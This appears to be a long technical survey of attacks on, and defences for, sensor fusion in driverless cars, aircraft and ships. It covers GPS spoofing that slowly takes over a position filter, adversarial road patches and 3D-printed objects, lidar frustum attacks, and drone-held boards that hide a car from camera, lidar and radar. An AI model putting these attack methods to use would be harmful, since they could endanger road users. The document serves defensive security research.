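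The 97% figure also depends on choosing the best settings for a drive after seeing its data. With settings chosen from other drives by the same vehicle, the average success rate was 84% for making the car leave the road and 81% for moving it into the oncoming lane. These are better estimates of what a prepared attacker might achieve, although they still assume the attacker can track the car's position to within centimetres while following it. Tripling the expected tracking and spoofing errors in the Sunnyvale tests reduced success to 84% and 74%.

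The number of other systems that share the weakness is less certain. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two open designs for general robots, but random offsets also drove those designs off the road in over 95% of attempts, so the result is weak evidence about a well-tuned car. The researchers could not test other driverless-car companies' software because it is not public. But the take-over effect follows from the filter's equations, so any company that uses a similar filter has reason to check for it.

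### Spoofed aircraft and ships

Armed forces transmit false satellite signals to misdirect drones and missiles, and nearby civilian receivers pick them up. In May 2026, a Royal Air Force aircraft carrying the British defence secretary flew over Estonia, near the Russian border. Its transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's position, suddenly began broadcasting a position 300 km away, with the aircraft moving at 11 km/h over a lake near St Petersburg. According to El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), a BBC report, the crew had to navigate with an older, less accurate system that runs alongside GPS. More than 100 passenger aircraft broadcast false positions that day.

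False positions spread because many systems on an aircraft take their position or time from the same receiver. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) lists map displays that shift by miles, wrong clocks, and faults in weather radar and passenger Wi-Fi. The ground-proximity warning can sound a "pull up" alert at a safe height because it looks up the terrain at the false position. Some pilots switch that warning off and disconnect the clocks from GPS by hand.

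About 900 flights a day encounter some kind of satellite interference, according to Hunt. Spoofing alone varies a lot from year to year. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, citing a report in The Telegraph, puts the number of spoofed flights on 1 August at 27 in 2023, 1,394 in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026.

Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) so that other crews can avoid collisions. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region. In *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, Hunt (2026) reports that some of them appeared to be at airports, on Iranian land or at a nuclear power plant.

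The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* attributes the grounding to spoofing that disoriented the crew, and says salvage took more than five weeks. This is a researcher's account, not an official finding. In a talk reported in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, counted two groundings and one collision caused by satellite interference in 2025, at a total cost of about $100 million.

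Most of these attacks were crude. An ordinary Kalman filter with an innovation gate would have rejected a 300 km jump at first, so the transponder presumably passed on the receiver's position without comparing it with other data. The incidents show that large-scale spoofing is practical and that many onboard systems lack a basic cross-check. They are weaker evidence about slow attacks like FusionRipper, which a crew or an analyst looking for sudden jumps would probably not notice.

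Jamming a receiver before sending it false signals can also defeat a gate. Faragher explains in *Navigating blind* that strong jamming first drowns out the true satellites. The receiver then searches for anything like a satellite signal and locks onto the louder false one. During the jamming, the position filter has only its inertial sensors, so its gate widens. If the inertial position drifts by 18 m in a minute, as in the earlier example, an illustrative three-sigma gate would be 54 m. A false fix 50 m away would pass, and because the gain would be almost 1, it would replace the estimate almost completely.

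Jamming alone is easier to recognise, because the receiver loses its position and can signal the loss. A medical aircraft crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, killing four people, after military jamming had disrupted its GPS. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that the pilots had received a warning beforehand, and that the controller gave them headings and persuaded the military to stop. The military resumed jamming after the pilots reported the airport in sight. The NTSB has not determined the cause of the crash, so it is too early to blame the jamming.

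How long an error lasts after the interference ends depends on the equipment. In the Gulf, the interference itself typically lasted three to four hours per event. Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) reports that experts advise resetting every aircraft system after an affected flight to clear corrupted data from memory. This suggests that some errors persist after the aircraft leaves the area, until someone clears them.

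### Tighter gates and cumulative tests

The simplest response to a slow attack is to narrow the gate. In the worked example, this would affect five successive fixes as follows.

| Gate | Honest fixes rejected | Largest shift in five fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m (three sigma) | 1 in 370 | 2.7 m |
| 0.98 m (the 3.841 limit) | 1 in 20 | 1.8 m |
| 0.5 m (one sigma) | 1 in 3 | 0.9 m |

Narrowing the gate slows the attacker but never stops the drift, and the filter soon rejects many more genuine fixes. At one fix a second, a three-sigma gate rejects a genuine fix about every six minutes, and the 3.841 limit rejects one every 20 seconds. Each rejection also leaves the filter more uncertain, which widens the gate again. A narrow gate also makes take-over easier, because the software rejects correct lidar readings sooner after the estimate has moved.

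A cumulative test looks for many small differences in a row. The usual version, called CUSUM, keeps a running total. At each reading it adds the size of the difference, subtracts an allowance b for normal noise, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + |νₙ| − b)

The software raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. If the allowance is 0.6 m and the limit is 2 m (both illustrative), and random noise is ignored, each of the attacker's 1.4 m innovations adds 0.8 m to the total, so the third fix triggers the alarm. If the software tests each fix before applying it, the estimate has moved only 1 m by then.

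An attacker who knows the allowance can keep the innovations at 0.6 m and never raise the total. Each fix then moves the estimate 0.22 m, so moving it 2.5 m takes 12 fixes instead of five, which gives the lidar more time to correct the error. But the test also reacts to persistent errors that no attacker caused. Satellite signals reflecting off a tall building might shift every fix by 1 m while the lidar keeps the estimate in place. The total then passes 2 m at the sixth fix, and the car raises a false alarm. A larger allowance prevents this but lets an attacker move the estimate faster without being detected.

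### Checking the lane and the terrain

Both tests above compare satellite fixes with an estimate that those fixes have already influenced. A reading that plays no part in the estimate is harder to corrupt in this way. Small robots can check their position against a model of their own motion, which predicts where a steering command should have taken them. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) adapted such a check to cars and found that it gave very many false alarms and did little better than random guessing. Cars move in more complicated ways than small robots, and a dangerous error can be less than half a metre.

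The same researchers had more success with lane markings. Their defence, LD³, computes the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and the map and once from the camera's view of the lane lines, and applies a CUSUM test to the difference. Lane detection measures the quantity the attacker is trying to change and is not already an input to Apollo's position filter.

LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks in testing before the car touched a lane line, with no false alarms. But the attacks began at successive moments in just four recorded drives, so they overlap heavily. Four drives are also too few to tell whether a false alarm would happen once in a hundred hours or once in ten thousand. Because the recordings were of normal driving, the researchers had to calculate what the camera would have recorded if the car had drifted. They later confirmed the basic behaviour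 in a simulator and on a full-size test chassis, which stopped within its lane with LD³ on and left the lane with it off.

The false-alarm rate matters because LD³ responds to an alarm by stopping the car where it is. Braking at LD³'s chosen rate of 4 m/s² from 26 m/s, the fastest average speed in the test, the car travels about 86 m before it stops. Missing lines and places where lanes split or merge are likely causes of false alarms. LD³ uses lane widths from the map to interpret such markings, and switches detection off where the map shows no markings, as at many junctions. Of 1,813 FusionRipper attempts, only 15 reached their goal in places without mapped markings. Those attempts did not aim for junctions, so an attacker who waits for one might succeed more often.

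Lane lines also give almost no information about the car's position along the road. Because every lane has a centre, an error of exactly one lane width looks like no error. But a slow attack has to pass through smaller errors first, and the check can detect those.

In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) also compare camera data with a map. After detecting an attack, they use another Kalman filter to recover the position. They report timely detection and recovery in a simulator and on public driving data. Recovery would let the car continue instead of stopping in traffic, but Shen, Won and colleagues warn that the corrected position also comes from sensor fusion, so an attacker can take it over in the same way.

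Aircraft and ships can check their position against the ground or seabed beneath them. An aircraft can subtract its measured height above the ground from its altitude to get the ground's elevation, then compare that with the terrain map at its supposed position. A ship can compare its depth sounder's reading with a chart. The check is useful over mountains or an uneven seabed but nearly useless over a plain, where a position 50 km away may have the same elevation. Outdated charts, tides and tall buildings would cause false alarms.

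A check that raises too many false alarms can do more harm than good. Hunt reports that Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, fears pilots will lose trust in critical safety systems as they get used to false terrain warnings. A terrain warning system that verified the satellite position before telling pilots to pull up could remove some of those warnings, but it would have to avoid suppressing a real one when the map is wrong.

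An attacker who knows about an independent check can try to stay below its threshold or deceive it directly. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested LD³ against an ideal attacker with full knowledge of the defence. LD³ kept the car's deviation too small for the attack to succeed. It also stopped the car safely when the attack targeted lane detection instead. They did not test an attacker who manipulates the satellite signal and the lane markings together, which they considered too difficult at the time.

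## Training a fusion network for missing and conflicting inputs

Engineers can read an innovation gate or a voting rule and work out what it will do when sensors conflict. A neural network that fuses sensor features also learns a rule for resolving conflicts, but that rule is spread across millions of weights, and nobody can work out what it will do by reading them.

### Inside one cell of the grid

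BEVFusion, a well-established camera-lidar design, combines features from the two sensors on a bird's-eye-view grid. As Essl, Moscati and colleagues explain in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), each grid cell has a list of camera numbers and a list of lidar numbers. The network joins the lists end to end, and further layers turn the result into boxes around objects. Other designs average the two lists or keep the larger number at each position.

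A much smaller network shows how fusion can hide a conflict. Suppose the radar and the camera each supply one number between 0 and 1, r and c, for the cell 80 m ahead. The network computes the score 4r + 6c − 5 and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−score)). If the radar detects an object with full confidence and the camera detects nothing, then r = 1, c = 0 and the score is −1. If both sensors supply weak evidence, with r = c = 0.4, the score is also −1. The output is 27% in both cases, so the braking software cannot distinguish a contradiction from two faint detections. Training compares the network's boxes with the correct ones and includes no target for disagreement, so it does not teach the network to report it.

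Other networks fuse by attention. For each grid cell or candidate object, the network computes a query q, and for each camera feature a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The camera's contribution is the sum of aᵢvᵢ, where

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ/√d)

and d is the length of the query. The weights aᵢ always add up to one, so even if fog has spoiled every camera feature, the formula still spreads the full weight over them. In one version that Essl and colleagues tested, the network multiplies the camera's contribution by a gate before adding it to the lidar features. The gate is a single learned number, which stays the same whatever condition the camera is in.

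Some camera-radar detectors resolve the conflict even earlier. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, they commonly generate candidate objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a candidate. In the running example, the camera shows open road, so such a network has no candidate at 80 m and discards the radar return.

*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a damaged sensor supplies blurred images or sparse lidar points, the encoder still produces features of the expected shape, and the fusion step processes them like any others.

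### Why training favours one sensor

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average error over many recordings, so a sensor that is usually more accurate gets most of the influence. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a van from a lidar with a typical error of 0.3 m and a camera with a typical error of 3 m. If the errors are independent, the best fixed combination gives the lidar 99% of the weight. If dirt then puts the lidar reading off by 10 m, the fused distance is also off by about 10 m, even though the camera's typical error is still 3 m. A large network can learn to rely less on the lidar when its data look wrong, but only if the training data contain enough examples of bad lidar data.

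When one input is enough to fit the training data, training also does little to teach the network to use another. *LangForce* (2026) reports an example from robotics. A model given camera images but no instructions completed 44.6% of tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for a model given both, because the scene usually revealed the task. This doesn't prove that the second model ignored its instructions, but training did little to make it use them.

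Engineers measure a network's reliance on each sensor by removing one sensor at a time. Essl and colleagues did this on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They compared two grid-based networks, BEVFusion and UniBEV, with their own SB-BEVFusion, which they trained with sensors missing. The nuScenes detection score runs from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with the accuracy of each box.

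| Sensors available | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.697 |
| Lidar only | 0.536 | 0.653 | 0.696 |
| Camera only | 0.107 | 0.424 | 0.244 |

BEVFusion loses 24% of its score without the camera and 85% without the lidar. Removing a sensor takes away information, but it also gives the network an input unlike anything in its training. SB-BEVFusion, a nearly identical network, scores almost as well with the lidar alone as with both sensors. Most of BEVFusion's loss without the camera therefore comes from a lack of training for that case, and the camera itself adds little to this score.

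### Scores with damaged sensors

A fusion network can perform worse with a degraded sensor than with that sensor switched off. When Essl and colleagues removed lidar beams at the highest severity, UniBEV scored 0.398, compared with 0.424 using the camera alone. UniBEV had no way to detect that it should ignore the remaining lidar data.

Fog may produce a much larger gap. In the most severe condition, which Essl and colleagues label "camera fog", all three networks scored between 0.34 and 0.37, far below their scores with clean lidar alone. If the fog affected only the images, switching off the camera would have nearly doubled SB-BEVFusion's score. But the comparison is unfair if the fog also degraded the lidar, as it does in other benchmarks.

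In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) corrupted nuScenes recordings in 16 ways, each at three severities, and tested six camera-lidar detectors and four networks that build road maps. Losing some camera views or some lidar echoes had little effect on the detectors, but losing both at once seriously degraded their performance. Scores in fog were stable at 300 m and 150 m of visibility but dropped sharply at 50 m, so a test in moderate fog would have missed the drop.

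IS-Fusion had the highest score of the detectors on clean data, 0.740, but kept only 62% of it on average under corruption, while CMT started at 0.729 and kept 67%. Among the four map builders, HIMap had the best clean score and kept the smallest share of it, about half. Ranking by share can be misleading, though, because HIMap started so far ahead that its average under corruption, about 37 out of 100, was still slightly the highest. Snow reduced all four map builders to between 19 and 24.

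### Five camera-radar networks under blur

*Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 poster by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, reported that five camera-radar networks got steadily worse as the camera image became more blurred. Two of the networks detect objects and three estimate distances across the image. The researchers disturbed one sensor at a time, without using knowledge of the networks' weights. They disturbed the camera with seven kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens, and the radar by falsifying distances, adding false points or removing real ones. The figures are in the full camera-radar study.

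The weakest vertical motion blur reduced the average precision of the two detectors by 14% and 20%, and the strongest reduced both by 25%. The effect on the distance networks was larger but varied. The weakest blur increased the most sensitive network's error by 251%, which is the study's headline figure, while the least sensitive network's error rose by less than 50%.

The 25% figure may understate how serious the detectors' losses are. Under most of the strong blurs, one detector's score levels off at about 0.35 and the other's at about 0.27. The researchers altered only the front camera's images. If the scores also count objects that other cameras see, this leveling off may mean that the front view, which a car needs for braking, had become almost useless for detection.

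Disturbing the radar had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced the detectors' average precision by less than 3%, and distance errors of 200% reduced it by 4% and 8%. The study attributes this partly to filters that discard radar points with no match in the image. These filters protect the network from false radar points, but they also leave the radar able to contribute little when the camera is wrong, so the radar in these networks would not work as a backup for a blinded camera. The disturbances were generic, and an attacker who designs a patch or a false signal against a particular network could do more damage.

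### Training with sensors missing

The most direct remedy is to remove sensors during training. SB-BEVFusion processes every training example three times, once with both sensors and once with each alone, in shuffled order. It scored 0.696 with the lidar alone and 0.244 with the camera alone, compared with 0.536 and 0.107 for BEVFusion. With both sensors, it scored slightly lower than BEVFusion, at 0.697 compared with 0.703.

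The gain was much smaller for sensors that were present but damaged. Averaged over all the corruptions, SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its clean score and BEVFusion kept 74.9%. When a sensor is missing, SB-BEVFusion skips the fusion step and uses the remaining features. But a lidar that has lost half its beams still counts as present, so the network fuses its features as usual.

Marking a missing input explicitly helps, because a network could otherwise mistake a black image for a dark scene. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robots by excluding missing camera views from attention. Its training includes both permanent and intermittent gaps. A car would still need a way to decide when a dirty camera counts as missing.

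### Expert branches, quality estimates and repairs

A network can also contain separate branches, often called experts, for different sensor conditions. Thai and colleagues describe one called MoME, which has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a joint branch. A learned selector assigns each candidate object to one branch. If mud covered the left camera, the selector could use the lidar branch for objects on that side and the joint branch elsewhere. Thai and colleagues found that MoME kept 80.1% of its average precision in a test of severe sensor failures. But the selector is also a trained network that uses the same features, so a fault missing from its training could make it choose the wrong branch. The extra branches also require more computation.

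The camera-radar study proposes estimating each sensor's quality continuously and reducing the influence of a poor one. One of its suggested measures compares the distances that the camera and the radar report, d_c and d_r, with their estimated uncertainties σ_c and σ_r:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r)

The study's version adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose the camera puts a van at 95 m and the radar puts it at 80 m, with uncertainties of 5 m and 0.3 m. Then e = 15/5.3 ≈ 2.8, which indicates a conflict. If glare affects the camera and its software correctly raises the uncertainty to 20 m, e falls to 0.7 and the system can rely on the radar. If the software keeps reporting 5 m, e stays at 2.8, which still indicates a conflict but doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The researchers have not tested the proposal.

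Thai and colleagues try to repair damaged features before fusion. They add small correction layers to an already trained detector and train only those layers, using artificially corrupted data. Across 20 kinds of corruption in KITTI recordings, this raised one detector's average precision for cars from 73.7 to 77.0 out of 100, while its score on clean data stayed at about 86. The largest gains were in rain, from 42.0 to 62.2, and in snow, from 34.6 to 54.7. The score almost didn't change with random noise in the camera image.

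Repair is attractive for a company that has already validated a detector and doesn't want to retrain it, although the new layers would also need validation. It may recover much less than a new design. RoboFusion, a detector built for noisy inputs, has a published score of about 85 in the same snow test, but Thai and colleagues warn that published scores are hard to compare directly because test set-ups differ.

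### Keeping single-sensor outputs

After any of these changes, the network still produces a single list of objects, so the rest of the vehicle cannot detect a conflict between the sensors. Engineers can add a detection stage to each sensor's encoder and compare the separate lists, much as each of BMW's channels checks for danger with one sensor.

This comparison works only if each sensor's own output is good. SB-BEVFusion has an average precision of 0.64 with the lidar alone but only 0.20 with the camera alone. Its two lists would disagree about many objects even on a clear day with both sensors working, which would make real conflicts hard to pick out. UniBEV reaches 0.35 with the camera alone, but its average precision with both sensors is slightly lower than SB-BEVFusion's, at 0.64 against 0.67. A designer may have to accept a small loss like this to get a camera output good enough to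 compare with the lidar's.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a different check. A learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs explicit objects as well as learned features. A separate onboard layer verifies the path that the driving model generates. This layer could keep the vehicle from following a dangerous path, whatever caused it. But if the layer relied only on the fused objects, it could not detect an obstacle that fusion had removed. Waymo does not say which sensor data the layer uses.

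### Answers without an image

Waymo also uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and can describe them in words. It can recognise rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Its training on text and images also gives it a prior, which no engineer set, about what usually happens on a road. When the image is poor, the model may give the answer that this prior favours and express as much confidence as it would with a clear image.

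*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving 12 models black images with questions about driving scenes. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the real image and 59.5% with a black one. People scored 93.3% with the real image. Some models did depend on the image. For example, the largest Qwen2-VL model's score fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without it.

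This was partly because the questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, which is often enough to guess how a vehicle is moving. When a question mentioned that the image was damaged, some models replied that they could not tell, but they seldom said so otherwise. *DriveAction* (2025) presents selected examples in which GPT-4.1 needed visual and language information to choose the right driving action. These examples show that such information can matter, but not how often.

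More recent models have similar problems. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under glare, fog, motion blur and partial lens blockage. On questions from French driving theory tests, accuracy hardly changed. On questions about the objects in a scene, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare, so a car could not have used this confidence to detect a blinded camera.

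A good driving score can hide the same fault in a model that controls a vehicle. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) found that always choosing "slow" in a motorway simulator led to a crash in 3.1% of runs, while a scripted controller given every vehicle's position crashed in 37.5%. Qwen3.5-9B crashed in only one of 12 runs, but it chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions. When the researchers mirrored the scene, which should swap left and right, none of six models swapped its steering decisions correctly more than 13.4% of the time.

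These were general-purpose models that had not been trained for driving, and two of them were fairly good at recognising a close vehicle ahead. The researchers combined those two models' answers for each image and its mirror image, counting a hazard when at least two of the four answers reported one. This reached 95.4% accuracy, averaged over hazardous and safe frames. The researchers recommend using such models to warn of hazards and leaving the steering to other software.

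A model trained for driving can still plan a path into an obstacle that its internal features represent. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which explains its reasoning in words and then generates a path. With a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of its simulated paths hit it, even though a simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal visual features. In a test with continuous replanning, placing a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough.

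The planned speed depended mainly on the car's recent speed. Removing the speed history changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking all the cameras. In ordinary driving, a car's recent speed is a good guide to its speed over the next few seconds. Recordings rarely show a car moving towards a stationary obstacle in its path, because human drivers avoid this, so standard tests can also miss the planner's overreliance on recent speed.

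The model's explanations are no better as a check. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

Without retraining the model, they then added a penalty for overlapping the obstacle while the model was generating its path. When the penalty used the obstacle's exact position, the share of colliding paths fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. When it used a position estimated from the model's own visual features, the share fell from 65.0% to 11.7% at simulated sites the researchers had kept out of training. They have not found a way to trigger the correction reliably in surroundings that look different, where a wrong estimate could make the car brake for an object that isn't there.

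## Working out how an attacker would exploit the fusion rule

Glare, dirt and fog can mislead a fusion network by accident, but an attacker can search for the input that does the most harm. The fusion rule determines which sensors that input has to reach. To find these weaknesses before an attacker does, engineers start with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

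### Goals, access and knowledge

An attacker can hide a real object so that the vehicle hits it, or create a phantom object so that the vehicle brakes or swerves. Khan and colleagues also list attacks that shift an object's bounding box, so that the vehicle tracks it in the wrong place. An attacker can also try to trigger the fallback, the simpler system or manoeuvre that takes over when the vehicle can't rely on its main one. This requires only a sensor disagreement serious enough to stop the vehicle, not a convincing false object.

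An attacker at the roadside can place objects in the sensors' view or send light and radio signals into them. An attacker who has broken into the vehicle's internal network can change the data after the sensors have recorded it. Breaking in is difficult, but the attacker then doesn't have to aim at a moving vehicle.

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A grey-box attacker knows part of the design, and a black-box attacker can only observe what the system does. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar usually assume white-box knowledge.

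In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) defend the white-box assumption by arguing that some driving software is public and that an attacker could buy the same model of car and take it apart. This argument holds up well for open platforms such as Baidu's Apollo, but it is weaker for a driverless taxi, which the public can't buy.

Zhu and colleagues also let the attacker choose the road, the weather and the car to hide, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Engineers therefore shouldn't treat the pass rate at random places as the system's chance of resisting an attack. If an attack works in only one place in a hundred, the system will pass 99% of tests at random places, but an attacker who can rehearse in a simulator will find the place where the attack works and carry it out there.

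### How many sensors an attacker has to deceive

For a voting rule, the attacker's task is easy to count. Suppose a car has n sensors, all working, and brakes when at least k of them report an obstacle. To create a phantom, the attacker has to make k sensors report one. To hide a real obstacle, the attacker has to leave fewer than k reports, which means silencing n − k + 1 sensors. With three sensors the numbers are:

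| Brake if an obstacle is reported by | Sensors to deceive to hide an obstacle | Sensors to deceive to create one |
|---|---|---|
| any sensor | 3 | 1 |
| at least two of three | 2 | 2 |
| all three sensors | 1 | 3 |

With n sensors, the number an attacker must compromise to create a phantom and the number needed to hide an obstacle always add up to n + 1, so changing the vote threshold only makes one attack harder by making the other easier. Adding a sensor raises the total by one. If the rule changes from two votes out of three to two out of four, for example, an attacker still needs two sensors to create a phantom but needs three instead of two to hide an obstacle.

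The same count works for a probability rule. In the running example, the car brakes if the probability of an obstacle is above about 1%. If an attacker stops the camera from reporting a real obstacle, the radar's report raises the probability to only 0.46%. If the attacker stops the radar instead, the odds are (1/999) × (0.10/0.99) × 47.5, which gives a probability of 0.48%. The car drives on in both cases. With these figures, the rule behaves like the "all" vote, because the attacker can hide an obstacle by deceiving either sensor but must deceive both to create a false one.

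These counts can make an attack look harder than it is. Fog may already have stopped the camera from detecting objects, which leaves the attacker one fewer sensor to defeat. A single object can also affect several sensors at once, so defeating three sensors doesn't necessarily require three separate attacks.

### Attacking the sensor that the network relies on

In a trained network, the sensors rarely have equal influence. The small network in the previous section computed a score of 4r + 6c − 5 from a radar value r and a camera value c. For a real object that both sensors detect fully, the score is 5 and the output is 99%. If an attacker suppresses the radar value to 0, the output is still 73%, but suppressing the camera value instead lowers it to 27%. With a detection threshold of 50%, an attacker can therefore hide the object by attacking only the camera. Attacking only the camera can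 also create a false object, since c = 1 and r = 0 give 73%.

For large networks, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, developed a method for finding the parts of a camera image that matter most. An optimiser may alter any part of the image, but pays a penalty for each area it alters. It minimises

L = L_scores + λ · L_mask,

where L_scores is the mean squared confidence of the detected objects, L_mask grows with the altered area, and λ sets the balance between them. The areas that remain altered at the end are those where a change lowers the detector's confidence most. The researchers call a network object-sensitive if the alteration is on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

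They applied this to six camera-lidar networks. Four were object-sensitive. The other two, separate designs both called BEVFusion, were globally sensitive, so a printed patch on the road might disturb detection of everything near it. The researchers tested such a patch on nuScenes recordings by inserting it digitally into the camera images and leaving the lidar data unchanged. The table gives the mean average precision.

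| Network | Without the patch | With a patch on the road |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 |

The study's main result, a fall from 0.824 to 0.353, is therefore the worst of six cases, and four networks were unaffected. BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242, although the lidar was still measuring every pedestrian correctly. Essl and colleagues found that a BEVFusion network lost 24% of its detection score without a camera. The two studies used different scores and scenes, but the comparison suggests that an adversarial image can do more harm than a missing one.

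A patch attached to the target object worked against all six networks. It lowered the average confidence for that object from 0.728 to 0.156 and left the detection of other objects almost unchanged. Object-sensitive networks are therefore still vulnerable to camera attacks, but the attacker has to attach a patch to each object they target.

Both attacks assume white-box access, because the optimiser needs the network's gradients. The researchers also designed the road patch for one chosen place and a stationary car, such as one waiting at a junction. The patch could still hide pedestrians and vehicles that were not there when it was designed.

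In their physical test, they photographed pedestrians on a closed road with and without a printed patch, using a camera on a tripod. They then replaced the front view in 30 recorded frames with these photographs, with people standing in matching positions, and kept the original lidar data. The average confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This is evidence that the pattern still works after it is printed and photographed. However, the test was limited because it involved no car and the lidar never scanned the patch.

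### Making the sensors agree on something false

If a network gives both sensors real influence, an attacker may have to deceive both so that they agree, and most fusion rules treat agreement as strong evidence. In the running example, the probability of an obstacle is 81% when the radar and the camera both report one. This assumes that they are wrong together only by chance, on 0.02% of empty stretches. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers produce matching false reports on another 0.01%. The probability falls only to 74%, and braking is still the right decision. Every car that meets such an attack would brake for an obstacle that isn't there, but because the attacks are rare, engineers would see little sign of them in statistics from ordinary driving.

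In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues deceived both sensors with a single 3D-printed object. An object's shape affects both where laser pulses return from and how it looks in an image, so one well-chosen shape can mislead two detectors. The review by Khan and colleagues lists tests of this attack in two driving simulators and on KITTI recordings.

An attacker can also succeed by manipulating one sensor so that its data matches what another sensor correctly detects. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this with the "frustum attack". A frustum is the region of space behind a rectangle in the camera image, shaped like a pyramid with its top cut off. Because a camera does not measure distance, a false lidar object anywhere in the frustum of a real car can match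 the camera's rectangle for that car.

The overlap test described earlier can accept a false car at the wrong distance. Suppose a real car is 80 m away, and false lidar points form a car of the same size at distance d on the same line of sight. The width and height of a projected box are inversely proportional to distance, so one rectangle lies inside the other and their overlap (IoU) is the ratio of their areas, (d/80)² for a nearer false car and (80/d)² for a farther one. With the illustrative threshold of 0.5, the false car passes anywhere between 57 m and 113 m. The match confirms that a car is present, but if the software takes its distance from the lidar, that distance may be wrong. The real lidar points at 80 m may still be present, in which case the matching code has to choose between two lidar boxes for one camera rectangle.

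The frustum attack doesn't require access to the network's weights or manipulation of the camera. Khan and colleagues say its tests included a simulator and recorded driving data. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes the resulting objects as plausible in type but physically implausible, so a defender can check for physical plausibility.

### A parked car hidden from three sensors

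A car with radar as well as camera and lidar seems much harder to deceive, because earlier attacks on radar were hard to carry out. They sent false signals from a transmitter. According to Zhu and colleagues, some needed synchronisation to within a billionth of a second, and others worked only from a fixed angle and distance. Researchers testing these attacks either connected the transmitter to the radar by cable or kept both stationary.

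To hide a car without transmitting any signals, Zhu and colleagues placed small boards near it, each with a printed pattern and a metal surface. The pattern misleads the camera's network, and the board's reflections change the shape that the lidar records. The metal blocks part of the radar signal and reflects it away from the receiver like a tilted mirror, which weakens the echo from the hidden car.

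An attacker can also hide an object by exploiting how radar avoids false alarms. Radar software discards echoes below a threshold that it sets from the background noise, because a lower threshold would produce too many false alarms from trees and lamp posts. The attack therefore only has to push the object's echo below that threshold, rather than eliminate it.

In the physical test, the researchers repeatedly drove a full-size car fitted with all three sensors towards another car, from 30 m away to 5 m away, while two drones each held a board. The table gives the share of recorded frames in which each sensor's software detected the car ahead.

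| | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the boards | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| With the boards | 4% | 7% | 0% |

The researchers counted the car as detected if any one sensor detected it, which is the hardest voting rule for an attacker who wants to hide something. Even so, the attack succeeded in 90% of 351 frames. No other way of combining the three lists of detections could have found the car in those frames, because it was missing from all three.

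The remaining 10% came mostly from close range. No sensor detected the car beyond 15 m. At least one detected it in 5% of frames between 15 m and 10 m, and in 24% between 10 m and 5 m. With the running example's reaction time and braking, a car travelling at 20 mph, the highest speed in the test, needs about 11 m to stop, so most of these detections came too late.

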